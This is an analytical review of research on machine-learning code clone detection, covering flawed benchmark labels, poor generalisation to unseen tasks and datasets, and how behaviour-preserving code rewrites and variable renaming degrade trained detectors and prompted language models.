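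Clone datasets built from contest programs rely on the judging site's tests to check that solutions are correct. *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes OJClone as 500 solutions to each of 104 problems, all of which passed every test. Two solutions to the same problem form a clone pair, and two solutions to different problems form a non-clone pair. If the tests are thorough, the clone labels come fairly close to functional equivalence. The non-clone pairs are easy to recognize, though, because the programs solve unrelated problems.

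Al-omari, Roy and Chen built *SemanticCloneBench* on the idea that correct answers to the same question should do the same thing. They took functions of at least ten lines from up-voted answers, removed near-copies with NiCad, and had two students judge pairs until each language had 1,000 clones. The students accepted 4,000 of 7,431 pairs, so even up-voted answers to the same question often did not do the same thing.

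The accepted pairs can also behave differently. One pair is two C# functions that convert a string to an integer. Both convert "42" to 42, but given "-5", one returns −5 and the other −25, because neither programmer allowed for a minus sign. The functions are equivalent only if inputs are restricted to strings of digits. SemanticCloneBench also has no non-clones, so later researchers made some by pairing answers to different questions, which again produces pairs that are easy to classify.

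### Why near-perfect scores looked like understanding

Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, repeated the experiment behind most of the early optimism. He trained five neural detectors on a widely used subset of BigCloneBench and tested them on other pairs from the same subset. All five reached an F1 between 0.93 and 0.95. Three conventional tools, which compare normalised text or program structure, found about 1% of the clones.

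In 95% of BigCloneBench's clone pairs, the two methods share less than half of their lines or tokens. Finding nearly all of these pairs still does not show that a detector has learned what the code does. The methods in some labelled pairs do different things, and the test pairs are only further examples of tasks from training.

### What the BigCloneBench labels are worth

Two methods that both copy a file can have little else in common. One accepted "Copy File" method is 762 lines long and copies a file as a small part of its work, yet the dataset pairs it with a three-line function that only copies a file. Another accepted method prints a configuration file to the screen.

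Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022), in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, checked a sample of such pairs by hand and rejected 86% of them. According to Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, the sample was 100 "Copy File" pairs and the standard was strict, requiring that functionality to be the main or only purpose of both methods.

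The 2025 study by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul covered all 43 functionalities. They drew 406 pairs from the class with the least shared text and accepted 27 as similar, so they judged 93% of the labels wrong. They initially disagreed about 42 pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.48). Because they were known critics of the dataset and not neutral judges, they also gave the pairs to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which agreed with them on 394. Answering "not similar" every time would have matched them on 379, so the kappa of 0.74 is a fairer measure of agreement. GPT-4o also found a bug in one palindrome checker that both researchers had missed.

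The share of pairs accepted as clones still depends on how strict the judge is. In the 2025 sample, the researchers accepted 10 of the 211 "Copy File" pairs (5%), compared with 14% in the earlier check. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so they probably applied the standard more strictly the second time. Even then, their standard was much looser than functional equivalence. GPT-4o rejected five pairs of hashing methods, which compute a short fingerprint of some data, because the methods used different formulas, such as MD5 and SHA-1. The researchers kept these pairs as clones, although MD5 and SHA-1 never give the same output.

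The disagreement over BigCloneBench is therefore partly about what "clone" means. Its judges decided whether a method contains a functionality, and many of their labels are right in that sense but wrong if "clone" means "does the same thing". Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found 179 papers that used the dataset, of which 139 used it to evaluate semantic clone detection in a way that puts their results in doubt.

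They overestimate the damage to one result. For a detector with a reported precision of 99.8% and recall of 88.3%, they calculate a true precision of 6.7% and a true recall of 5.9%. The precision is correct if the detector accepts real and mislabelled clones at the same rate, but the recall would then stay at 88.3%, because the detector would still find that share of the real clones. Its F1 would be about 12% rather than the 6.3% they give, which is still far below the reported 93.7%.

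The dataset is still valid for its original purpose of measuring how many Type-1, Type-2 and Type-3 clones a tool finds. Those types require similar text, not similar behaviour, so the loose labels have little effect on that measurement. The conventional tools' low recall on the remaining pairs is probably also an underestimate, since most of those pairs are not clones by any strict standard.

Many papers use a modified copy of BigCloneBench from CodeXGLUE, a Microsoft collection of benchmarks for models of code. The copy contains 1,170,339 non-clone pairs, about four times as many as the original. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul traced one method through the data and found it labelled a non-clone of methods from other functionalities, which the original labels don't support. Methods from different functionalities can be clones under the loose rule. For example, copying a directory involves copying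 files, and at least 77 of the accepted "Copy Directory" methods call a method named `copyFile`, so they would be clones of the "Copy File" methods.

### Testing on tasks absent from training

Even with perfect labels, the high scores would not show that detectors can recognize equivalent programs in general. Researchers usually split the data at random, so a detector trains on some file-copying methods and is tested on others. Most neural detectors turn each program into a vector and compare the vectors of two programs. Because the data covers only a few dozen tasks, the vector can simply record which task a program performs. The detector can then score well by classifying known tasks.

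Liu and colleagues divided OJClone's 104 problems into seven groups. They trained ASTNN and TBCCD, two detectors that read a program's syntax tree, on pairs from one group and tested them on every group. On pairs from the training group that were not used in training, each detector averaged an F1 of 0.96. On the other six groups, ASTNN averaged 0.42 and TBCCD 0.48.

Some skill carried over, since only about one test pair in 15 was a clone and labelling every pair a clone would have earned an F1 of about 0.13. More varied training also helped. When the training data covered 89 problems instead of 15, with the same number of pairs, ASTNN's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.61 and TBCCD's from 0.48 to 0.63. Most of the gain came from the first 45 problems.

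*Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues, 2022) found a similar loss on BigCloneBench itself. Heinze reports that CodeBERT's recall fell from 0.96 to 0.52 on one of the paper's stricter test sets and to 0.33 on another, while its precision rose to 0.98 on both. The model still recognised non-clones but missed many of the clones.

Kitsios and colleagues argue that detectors in practice usually face functionalities that were not in their training data. Large software systems contain clones of far more functionalities than the 10 to 104 in the training sets, and a company searching its code for copies of a newly found security flaw cannot have trained its detector on that flaw. The nine leading detectors they reviewed had all been tested only on functionalities seen in training.

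They built a balanced version of BigCloneBench, with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 functionalities, and compared three detectors: CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which treats the layout of code as an image. In one test, they trained the detectors on 22 functionalities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for all 23. In two more tests, they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, or the reverse. The table gives F1 and accuracy. Half the pairs in every test were clones, so labelling everything a clone would give an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 50%. The contrastive rows show results for a remedy described below.

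| Detector | One functionality held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.86, 82% | 0.66, 50% | 0.63, 51% |
| CodeBERT, contrastive | 0.86, 83% | 0.84, 85% | 0.68, 67% |
| ASTNN | 0.77, 71% | 0.65, 49% | 0.43, 51% |
| ASTNN, contrastive | 0.74, 71% | 0.71, 62% | 0.68, 58% |
| CodeGrid | 0.67, 56% | 0.64, 51% | 0.50, 52% |
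| CodeGrid, contrastive | 0.76, 70% | 0.64, 51% | 0.67, 64% |

The three detectors had published F1 scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.98 on functionalities seen in training. Kitsios and colleagues report an average fall of 31 points on unseen functionalities, but this average understates the failure across datasets. With ordinary training, all three detectors were about 50% accurate on another dataset, which is no better than guessing. The detectors, especially CodeBERT, did better on held-out functionalities within BigCloneBench. The new balanced sample did not cause the drop, because the detectors still scored at least 0.92 on it when the training data included the same functionalities.

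### Prompted language models on the same pairs

Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models without training them: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained a definition of a clone, one clone pair, one non-clone pair, and the pair to judge. F1 ranged from 0.63 to 0.70 when the two example pairs came from the same functionality as the pair to judge, and from 0.59 to 0.68 when they came from another functionality.

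This average drop of about three points is weak evidence that the language models generalise better, because they lost only one relevant example while the trained detectors lost all their training on the task. The language models had also probably seen file-copying code many times in their original training. Their accuracy on unfamiliar functionalities was 63% to 68%, well below CodeBERT's 82%. Newer models have since overtaken all three language models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

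Mislabelled pairs also lower the models' scores. GPT-4o scored 0.59 here but agreed with Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's strict judgements on 97% of their pairs, so some of its apparent mistakes on BigCloneBench must have been correct rejections of mislabelled pairs.

When Kitsios and colleagues replaced BigCloneBench with OJClone, whose programs have one purpose each, the language models' F1 rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. The researchers attribute this to the clearer definition of a clone, and concede that the models may have memorised some of the solutions. The scores may also be high because the non-clones are easy to recognise. A model that only identified which problem each program solves would score very well but would miss a bug in one of two solutions to the same problem.

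### A remedy: contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Let dᵢ be the distance between the vectors for the two programs in pair i, and let yᵢ be 1 if they are clones and 0 if not. Over N pairs, Kitsios and colleagues minimise

L = (1/2N) Σ [ yᵢ dᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)² ]

Clones add to the loss whenever they are apart, but non-clones add to it only when they are closer than the margin m. This objective directly trains the network to compare programs, and the network can apply that comparison to a task that was not in its training data.

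It helped most when CodeBERT moved from BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench, where accuracy rose from 50% to 85%. CodeGrid stayed at chance in the same test. For the language models, the equivalent was a prompt whose clone and non-clone examples shared one program. This prompt raised Llama's F1 by five points and GPT-4o's by three, but did not significantly change the third model's.

ASTNN seemed to do slightly worse on held-out functionalities with contrastive training. Kitsios and colleagues examined its "Copy File" answers and found 37 pairs labelled as clones that only the contrastive version had rejected. By the strict definition, 33 of those were not clones, so the contrastive version had been marked wrong for rejecting them correctly.

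### Moving between datasets

Heinze ran the five detectors that had scored at least 0.93 on BigCloneBench on four other Java datasets without changing them. Their F1 fell to about 0.53 on average. On SemanticCloneBench and on a set of contest programs, none of the five reached the 0.67 that a detector would get by labelling every pair a clone. F1 penalizes detectors that label few pairs as clones, and some of the five did have real skill at telling clones from other pairs. For example, 78% of the SemanticCloneBench pairs that UniXcoder labelled as clones were clones.

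FEMPD is the most revealing of the four datasets. It contains pairs of Java methods and labels a pair as a clone only if the two methods are functionally equivalent. Its builders grouped methods by their input and output types, ran generated tests on them, and had people check the matches. Of its 2,194 pairs, 1,342 (61%) are clones. Among the pairs that each of the five detectors called clones, 62% to 70% were correct, only slightly better than the 61% expected from picking pairs at random. CodeBERT had the best F1, 0.76, but labelling every pair a clone would give the same score.

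NiCad, the text-matching tool, did badly on most of these datasets at its normal setting, which requires 70% similarity. But when Heinze varied that threshold, NiCad separated clones from non-clones better than the trained detectors on every dataset except FEMPD. So even in datasets meant to contain dissimilar clones, clone pairs share more text than non-clone pairs, and a detector can exploit this without analysing what the code does.

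*On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection* (Pinku, Mondal and Roy, 2024) similarly compares four main models. GMN is a network that matches syntax trees with added links for control flow and data flow. C4 is a version of CodeBERT trained contrastively on contest solutions in several languages. The table gives F1. I calculated accuracy from the paper's precision and recall, which is possible because about half the SemanticCloneBench pairs were clones.

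| Model | Trained and tested on BigCloneBench | Tested on SemanticCloneBench without training on it | Accuracy in that test | Trained and tested on SemanticCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.94 | 0.49 | 59% | 0.89 |
| GMN | 0.95 | 0.68 | 57% | 0.89 |
| CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.56 | 63% | 0.84 |
| C4 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 63% | 0.96 |

For the middle columns, the first three models were trained on BigCloneBench, and C4 was trained on its own dataset of contest solutions. Pinku and colleagues credit GMN with the best transfer of the first three because of its F1, but GMN got that score by labeling most pairs as clones, and its accuracy was the lowest of the four. Training on SemanticCloneBench itself restored most of the performance, so the models can learn the new dataset. However, its non-clones are answers to unrelated questions, so a model can score well on it without judging equivalence.

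### Which feature of the code mattered

Tests on held-out tasks can show whether a detector's skill transfers, but when it doesn't, they don't show what the detector was relying on. A new task changes the variable names, library calls and program length all at once. A new dataset may also change the coding style, the share of clones and what the label means.

Detectors probably rely partly on the names in code. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite an experiment on BigCloneBench in which a simple linear model given only those names did about as well as leading neural detectors. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness on OJClone. TBCCD builds its representation of each word from the word's characters, so it can handle names that were not in its training data. When Liu and colleagues gave TBCCD an ordinary vocabulary, which replaces unfamiliar words with a single "unknown" symbol, its F1 on new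 problems fell from 0.48 to 0.31. The character scheme did not improve ASTNN, so vocabulary explains only part of why detectors do worse on new problems.

Pinku and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of particular edits by applying 15 kinds of small automatic changes, called mutation operators, to SemanticCloneBench. Six alter comments or layout, four alter names or literal values, and five insert, delete or modify whole lines or parts of lines. None of the models had been trained on that dataset. Changes to comments and layout moved average F1 by less than half a point. Changes to lines lowered GMN's average by four points and raised ASTNN's by about six. C4's averages stayed within about one point of its original score, and the researchers concluded it was the most robust.

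Stable averages can hide large changes. Replacing text strings raised C4's recall from 0.71 to 0.90 and lowered its precision from 0.61 to 0.55, while its F1 hardly changed. Inserting a line raised ASTNN's F1 from 0.49 to 0.73, although an added line gives no new evidence that two programs behave alike.

The edits can also change a program's behaviour, as Pinku and colleagues acknowledge, but the pairs kept their original labels. Deleting `count += 1` from one version of `even_stats` would turn a clone pair into a non-clone pair, and this test would mark a model wrong for classifying it correctly.

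## What happens to clone detectors when the code is rewritten

Rewriting rules that preserve behaviour remove the doubt that the edits of Pinku and colleagues left about labels. If a detector classifies two programs as clones, but as non-clones after a rule has rewritten one of them, one of the classifications must be wrong, even if the dataset's label for the pair is unreliable.

### CloneGen and the search for damaging combinations

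*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduces CloneGen, a tool that searches for combinations of small rewrites that defeat a detector. Its 15 rules for C programs include renaming, converting loops and branches, replacing `i++` with `i=i+1`, replacing a constant such as 8 with a subtraction, and adding junk code. CloneGen lists every place in a program where a rule could apply and assigns each place a bit, 1 to rewrite it or 0 to leave it alone. One short program that splits a sum of money into banknotes has 45 such places, which allows 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion, combinations.

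CloneGen chooses among them in four ways. The simplest sets the bits at random. The second is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates to find the version with the most character edits. The third favours text that a simple statistical model predicts poorly. The fourth is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with the main reward given when a small detector called TextLSTM no longer classifies the rewritten program as a clone of the original. Rewriting the 52,000 programs of OJClone took under an hour with the random method and 168 hours with the neural network.

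Zhang and colleagues trained three detectors on the ordinary programs: TextLSTM, which treats code as plain text, and ASTNN and TBCCD, which use syntax trees. Each rewritten test set had 52,000 non-clone pairs and 52,000 clone pairs, and each clone pair matched a program with its rewritten version. These clone pairs should be easy to detect because the two programs share an algorithm and most of their structure. Each cell of the table gives the F1 after ordinary training, followed by the F1 after the retraining described below.

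| Test programs | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Random choice | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.96 |
| Most edits | 0.67, 0.95 | 0.59, 0.88 | 0.74, 0.95 |
| Least predictable text | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.68, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.87 |

Even random rewriting hurt detection, lowering ASTNN's score by 28 points. The reinforcement learner did the most damage to TextLSTM, as expected, because it had been trained on TextLSTM's predictions. Its rewrites also worked against ASTNN, but TBCCD withstood them fairly well, and its score fell most under the genetic algorithm.

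The size of these losses is uncertain for two reasons. First, the F1 scores of TextLSTM and ASTNN on rewritten code are lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside them, which suggests that they were averaged over clones and non-clones. ASTNN's score on ordinary programs follows the usual formula, so part of its drop may come from the different calculation. Second, some rewrites may have changed what the programs do. Zhang and colleagues rely on the definitions of their rules to preserve behaviour and don't report running the rewritten programs. Their rule for converting `for` to `while` doesn't handle `continue`, and another rule deletes `printf` calls that print fixed text, which can be the answer in a contest program.

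Zhang and colleagues also applied the rules in two groups, at every possible place and without a search. Average F1 was 0.88 after the twelve rules for names, loops, branches, expressions and statement order, and 0.74 after the other three, which add junk code, split constants, and delete comments and print statements. Older tools that compare text, tokens or syntax trees missed nearly all the clones that the four searches produced. NiCad found under 5%, and Deckard, which compares trees, found about 10%.

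### Training detectors on rewritten code

Adversarial training expands a model's training data with examples that fool it. Zhang and colleagues retrained the three detectors on the original programs plus an equal number of rewritten ones, a quarter from each kind of search. The detectors regained most of their lost performance, with almost no loss on ordinary code. On the reinforcement learner's programs, ASTNN's score rose from 0.53 to 0.87, but TBCCD's rose by only a point.

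The recovery looks larger than it is. The new training programs and the test programs were made from the same 52,000 originals with the same 15 rules and four searches, so the detectors only had to cope with familiar kinds of rewriting on familiar programs. In their work on Auto-SPT, Hooda and colleagues tested rules used in training separately from rules left out of it, and CodeBERT became only slightly more robust to the rules left out.

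Renaming variables can also change a clone detector's answer. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduced ALERT, an attack that replaces variable names with natural-looking alternatives until the model's answer changes. It succeeded on 27.79% of clone-detection attempts against CodeBERT. Fine-tuning CodeBERT on the successful attacks raised its robustness by 87.59%, measured only against ALERT.

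Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, tried several renaming attacks on the pretrained code models CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. They fine-tuned the models on the successful attacks and then attacked again. Of the four tasks they studied, clone detection gained the least robustness. With natural-looking names, the original attacks had succeeded on 14% to 18% of BigCloneBench pairs, and new ones still succeeded on 7% to 15% after fine-tuning. The gain was small partly because there was less room to improve than in some other tasks, where the same attacks had succeeded more than half the time.

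### Fifty-one rules and fourteen detectors

The study by Xu and colleagues is broader than CloneGen and better controlled. Their framework, Systematic Code Transformation (SCT), sorts its 51 rules by the level of code they change. Nine change names and constants, 20 change expressions, declarations and ordinary statements, and 22 change branches and loops. It also sorts them by kind of edit. Four reorder code, 12 add or remove redundant code, and 35 replace one construction with another.

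The main test applies all 51 rules wherever their conditions hold, with deletions first and insertions last so that the rules do not undo one another. Unlike CloneGen's reinforcement learner, SCT does not use a detector's output, so its variants are not selected as worst cases. They are still heavily rewritten, with padded constants, empty loops and dead branches.

Ten of the 14 detectors learn from labelled pairs, and the other four are language models that receive only a prompt. Two of the ten, xASTNN and DSFM, are earlier work by members of the same team. Only the second program in each test pair is rewritten. The first program, training data, prompts and decision thresholds stay the same. The execution tests found no change in behaviour, but they covered only the contest programs, so the equivalence of the BigCloneBench methods depends on the conditions of the rewriting rules.

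The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, of the ten trained detectors before and after the code is rewritten. FA-AST and GraphCodeBERT add information about how data or control moves through a program.

| Detector | Input | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | Tokens | 94.2 → 0.1 | 55.5 → 3.4 | 42.6 → 7.3 |
| CC2Vec | Tokens | 92.4 → 50.7 | 88.0 → 2.2 | 92.1 → 68.4 |
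| CodeBERT | Tokens | 94.0 → 78.5 | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
| Mamba | Tokens | 93.7 → 78.1 | 95.6 → 7.5 | 98.5 → 35.3 |
| ASTNN | Syntax tree | 95.9 → 88.6 | 93.0 → 28.8 | 97.2 → 73.8 |
| xASTNN | Syntax tree | 96.6 → 88.6 | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| DSFM | Syntax tree | 96.5 → 53.5 | 97.3 → 7.6 | 99.6 → 84.7 |
| MRT-OAST | Syntax tree | 76.7 → 38.6 | 100.0 → 14.6 | 99.7 → no result |
| FA-AST | Graph | 91.7 → 83.5 | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
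| GraphCodeBERT | Tokens and data flow | 94.5 → 83.4 | 94.8 → 11.8 | 99.3 → 64.9 |

In 21 of the 25 cases where a detector scored above 90% on the original dataset and has a score on the rewritten version, it lost at least 10 points. CodeBERT fell from 94.06% to 19.89% on Google Code Jam, where its answers changed from right to wrong on 24.01% of all pairs and from wrong to right on 1.13%. The losses varied little with randomness in the rewriting. Over three independently generated sets of rewrites, every detector with complete results lost F1 each time, and the standard deviation of its loss never exceeded 2.80 points.

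Of the four exceptions, ASTNN and xASTNN on BigCloneBench kept their F1 only by classifying nearly every pair as a clone. The other two are FA-AST on BigCloneBench and xASTNN on OJClone.

A detector's score on the original code was a poor predictor of its score after rewriting. On the same OJClone pairs, CodeBERT fell from 99.70% to 52.93%, while xASTNN fell from 99.25% to 90.35%. The type of input did not predict robustness either, since GraphCodeBERT lost less than CodeBERT on two datasets and more on the third. Even xASTNN's result on OJClone is limited evidence of understanding, because a detector can do well on that dataset by recognising which problem a program solves.

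### Which rewrites do the damage

Xu and colleagues applied the rules in groups to find the harmful ones. Reordering changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations of the trained detectors, and the largest fall was 2.10 points, even though the reordering rules changed 90.36% of the Google Code Jam programs. The detectors have probably learned to give little weight to the order of neighbouring statements, or never used it much.

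Adding or removing redundant code and replacing constructions did far more damage than reordering statements. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT lost 74.27 points when the rules added or removed redundant code, 28.96 when they replaced constructions, and 0.12 when they reordered statements. The kind of code that was most harmful to rewrite varied by dataset. Rewriting constants, for example writing 5 as `(7-2)`, hurt all nine detectors with results on OJClone more than rewriting any other target did; CodeBERT lost 24.66 points and ASTNN lost 19.94. On Google Code Jam, rewriting loops did the most damage to five of the ten detectors. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) had already found that attacks on clone detectors work best when they change names inside `for` statements.

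Detectors that take the same input also have different weak points. Mamba, CC2Vec and CodeBERT all take tokens, but on Google Code Jam, Mamba's performance fell most when constants were rewritten, CC2Vec's when ordinary statements were and CodeBERT's when loops were. A tester who used only one kind of rewrite could therefore get a very different ranking of these detectors depending on the kind chosen.

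### Repeating a rewrite, and writing it another way

Xu and colleagues applied each of the eight repeatable rules for four rounds, and scores fell at different rates. On Google Code Jam, inserting unused declarations such as `int t=0;` lowered the median detector's score by 1.93 points after one round and 27.05 after four. The drop from inserting small useless computations was about 25 points in each of the first two rounds and reached 70.34 by the fourth. On BigCloneBench, repeated arithmetic padding such as `a+0` had almost no effect on the median.

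The amount of added code does not explain these differences. After four rounds on Google Code Jam, adding useless computations and adding dead branches had each taken about 118 edits per program and made the programs about 4.35 times as long. But the median loss was 70.34 points for the computations and 48.39 for the branches. Neither addition changes what a program outputs, so a detector that discarded irrelevant code would have ignored both.

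A conversion can often be done correctly in more than one way. For example, a `for` loop can become a `while` loop or a `do-while` loop inside an `if`. Xu and colleagues applied such alternatives at the same places, with the same number of edits, and compared the errors. The two loop conversions lowered CodeBERT's score on Google Code Jam by similar amounts on average, 0.90 and 1.06 points, but often caused errors on different pairs. Of the pairs that became errors under at least one conversion, only 38% became errors under both.

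ASTNN, by contrast, lost 69.79 points under either conversion on the same test and made exactly the same errors both times. Two ways of turning an `if` into a `switch`, one with a shared branch body and one with a copy of the body for each case, also gave identical results for every trained detector in the comparison. So testing one construction is sometimes enough, but a benchmark builder can't know that without trying the others.

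### Prompted language models

The four language models received no training on clone pairs and were asked whether two functions "perform a similar task". Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash write out an answer. The fourth, TypeSafe AI's Jev, returns a score, and Xu and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as a yes.

The number of pairs each model judged is not reported, so the sample sizes in the table are inferred from the published percentages. The shares of answers that changed for GPT-OSS and Jev are all multiples of 0.25%, which fits 400 pairs per dataset. The other scores also fit 400 pairs if half the pairs were clones. The table shows F1 in percent.

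| Model | Pairs per dataset | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 to 400 | 55.2 → 47.9 | 83.7 → 68.3 | 85.9 → 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 40.6 → 40.9 | 99.2 → 73.2 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about 1,000 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 98.5 → 57.6 | 96.5 → 82.6 |
| Jev | 400 | 39.7 → 38.4 | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

On Google Code Jam, the prompted models held up much better than the trained detectors. Jev's F1 fell from 99.75% to 91.44% and DeepSeek's from 98.48% to 57.55%, while no trained detector ended above 43.5%. Some of that advantage is because about a fifth of the trained detectors' pairs were clones, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. With that mix of pairs and its own error rates unchanged, GPT-OSS would have scored about 62% on the rewritten code instead of 73%, still well ahead of the trained detectors.

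The small samples make small changes hard to interpret. Jev's loss of about one point on OJClone comes from four missed clones. Language models can also change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same pairs five times, and most models gave the same verdict every time on more than 90% of the pairs. Rerunning the original questions might therefore have changed as many of GPT-OSS's BigCloneBench answers as the rewriting did. Its result on Google Code Jam cannot be this kind of random variation, because 22.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right.

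On BigCloneBench, three of the four models accepted fewer than 41% of the labelled clones before rewriting, and DeepSeek accepted only 17.6%. Scores this low have little room to fall, so a stable score is not evidence of robustness. Zhu and colleagues found that other models did poorly on BigCloneBench. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.943 on solutions from CodeNet, a collection of contest programs, but all five models did much worse on BigCloneBench pairs chosen to have the same spread of textual similarity. BigCloneBench's loose labels are a likely cause.

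The study includes no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show the best that current models can do. It does show that a model with near-perfect scores on ordinary contest programs can miss many clones once the code is rewritten. DeepSeek missed 3% of the Google Code Jam clones before rewriting and 59.6% after it.

### Missed clones, false clones and shifted thresholds

A detector can fail on rewritten code by missing clones or by accepting non-clones. On Google Code Jam, DSFM's recall fell from 95.41% to 4.37%, while the share of non-clones it accepted rose only from 0.18% to 2.96%, so it classified almost no rewritten programs as clones. ASTNN on BigCloneBench did the opposite and failed mainly by accepting non-clones. DeepSeek never accepted a non-clone on Google Code Jam, even after rewriting, so all its errors there were missed clones. GPT-OSS made both kinds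 of error, and its false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 10%.

Most detectors compute a score for each pair and compare it with a fixed threshold. Rewriting the code could mix up the scores, so that clones no longer score higher than non-clones, or it could lower all the scores together, so that clones fall below the threshold but still rank above non-clones. Choosing a new threshold would fix only the second problem.

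AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen clone pair higher than a randomly chosen non-clone pair, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% means guessing. On Google Code Jam, eight trained detectors have AUC scores from both before and after the code was rewritten. Seven of them fell from between 95.88% and 100% to between 36.56% and 57.27%, which is close to guessing or worse. FA-AST kept some of its ranking ability, at 75.14%, and Jev kept nearly all of it, at 98.55%.

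Xu and colleagues then looked for the threshold that gives each detector its highest F1 on the rewritten test pairs. This search uses the correct labels, so its result is an upper limit on what recalibration could achieve. The seven detectors reached F1 scores of only 32.67% to 35.04%. Four of them scored about 32.7%, which is what labeling every pair a clone would give when about a fifth of the pairs are clones.

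ASTNN's F1 on OJClone fell from 97.21% to 73.75%, although its AUC was still 98.14%. The best threshold raised its F1 only to 76.91%. Only about one OJClone pair in 15 is a clone, so even a small share of high-scoring non-clones greatly reduces precision at any threshold. Jev gained far more from a new threshold on BigCloneBench, where its F1 on rewritten pairs rose from 38.43% to 78.42%. Its scores already separated the labelled clones from the rest fairly well, but the cut-off of 0.5 was too strict for that dataset.

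ASTNN and xASTNN have a further fault, unrelated to rewriting. They process programs in batches, pad the shorter ones with zeros to match the longest, and let the padding affect the result. A program's score can therefore depend on which other programs are in its batch. When Xu and colleagues ran each pair alone, ASTNN's F1 on the original BigCloneBench pairs dropped from 95.89% to 88.83%, about the score it would get by labelling every pair a clone. Rewriting then barely lowered its score, because it was already close to that baseline. On the other two datasets, both detectors lost more from rewriting than they had when run in batches.

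### Is the rewritten code only too long or too strange?

Much of SCT's output looks like padding, so one could object that the programs may no longer fit into the detectors' input and that they look unnatural.

The objection about length is partly right. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and Mamba cut off programs that exceed a length limit, which is about 398 tokens of the rewritten program for the first two. Padding pushed about half of the Google Code Jam programs past the limit. Xu and colleagues took the clone pairs each detector had originally recognised and compared programs that crossed the limit with programs that stayed within it, matched by type of rewrite and relative growth. The table gives the share of these pairs that each detector missed after the rewrite.

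| Dataset | Detector | Within the limit | Pushed over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | CodeBERT | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| BigCloneBench | GraphCodeBERT | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| BigCloneBench | Mamba | 1.8% | 16.1% |
| Google Code Jam | CodeBERT | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| Google Code Jam | GraphCodeBERT | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Google Code Jam | Mamba | 27.0% | 35.8% |
| OJClone | CodeBERT | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| OJClone | GraphCodeBERT | 6.6% | 17.6% |
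| OJClone | Mamba | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On BigCloneBench, nearly all the errors involved truncated code, so these three detectors may have done worse there mostly because some of the text was cut off. On the two contest datasets, the detectors also made many errors on programs short enough to avoid truncation. Truncation made the problem worse, but removing it would leave most of the problem for CodeBERT and Mamba.

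Rewrites that add almost no code are a cleaner test. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered ASTNN's score on Google Code Jam by 69.79 points, yet it barely lengthens a program, and `while` loops are ordinary Java. Another rule renamed 15 identifiers in one Google Code Jam program, changing `numCases` to `lie` and `caseNum` to `nPeeks`. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had each recognised all 21 of the program's clone pairs, but both rejected all 21 after the renaming. Xu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

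The new names in that example are odd, which raises the strangeness objection again. Wen and colleagues tested it by comparing random strings such as `IXSfZ` with names that a language model had suggested as natural. Three developers judged at least 97% of the random names unnatural, compared with 6% to 10% of the suggested ones. On clone detection, with a genetic algorithm and about the same number of attempts per program, random names changed 5.64% of correct verdicts and natural-looking names changed 16.82%. If strangeness were the cause, the random names should have changed more. However, random names did more damage when the models had to identify which contest problem a program solved.

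For CodeBERT on Google Code Jam, though, the objection is partly right. Converting `for` loops lowered its score by about one point, while adding and removing redundant code lowered it by 74. Much of the large loss that Xu and colleagues attribute to loops probably comes from inserted loops that never run, which programmers rarely write. A developer should expect CodeBERT to score much higher than 19.89% on a colleague's tidy refactoring.

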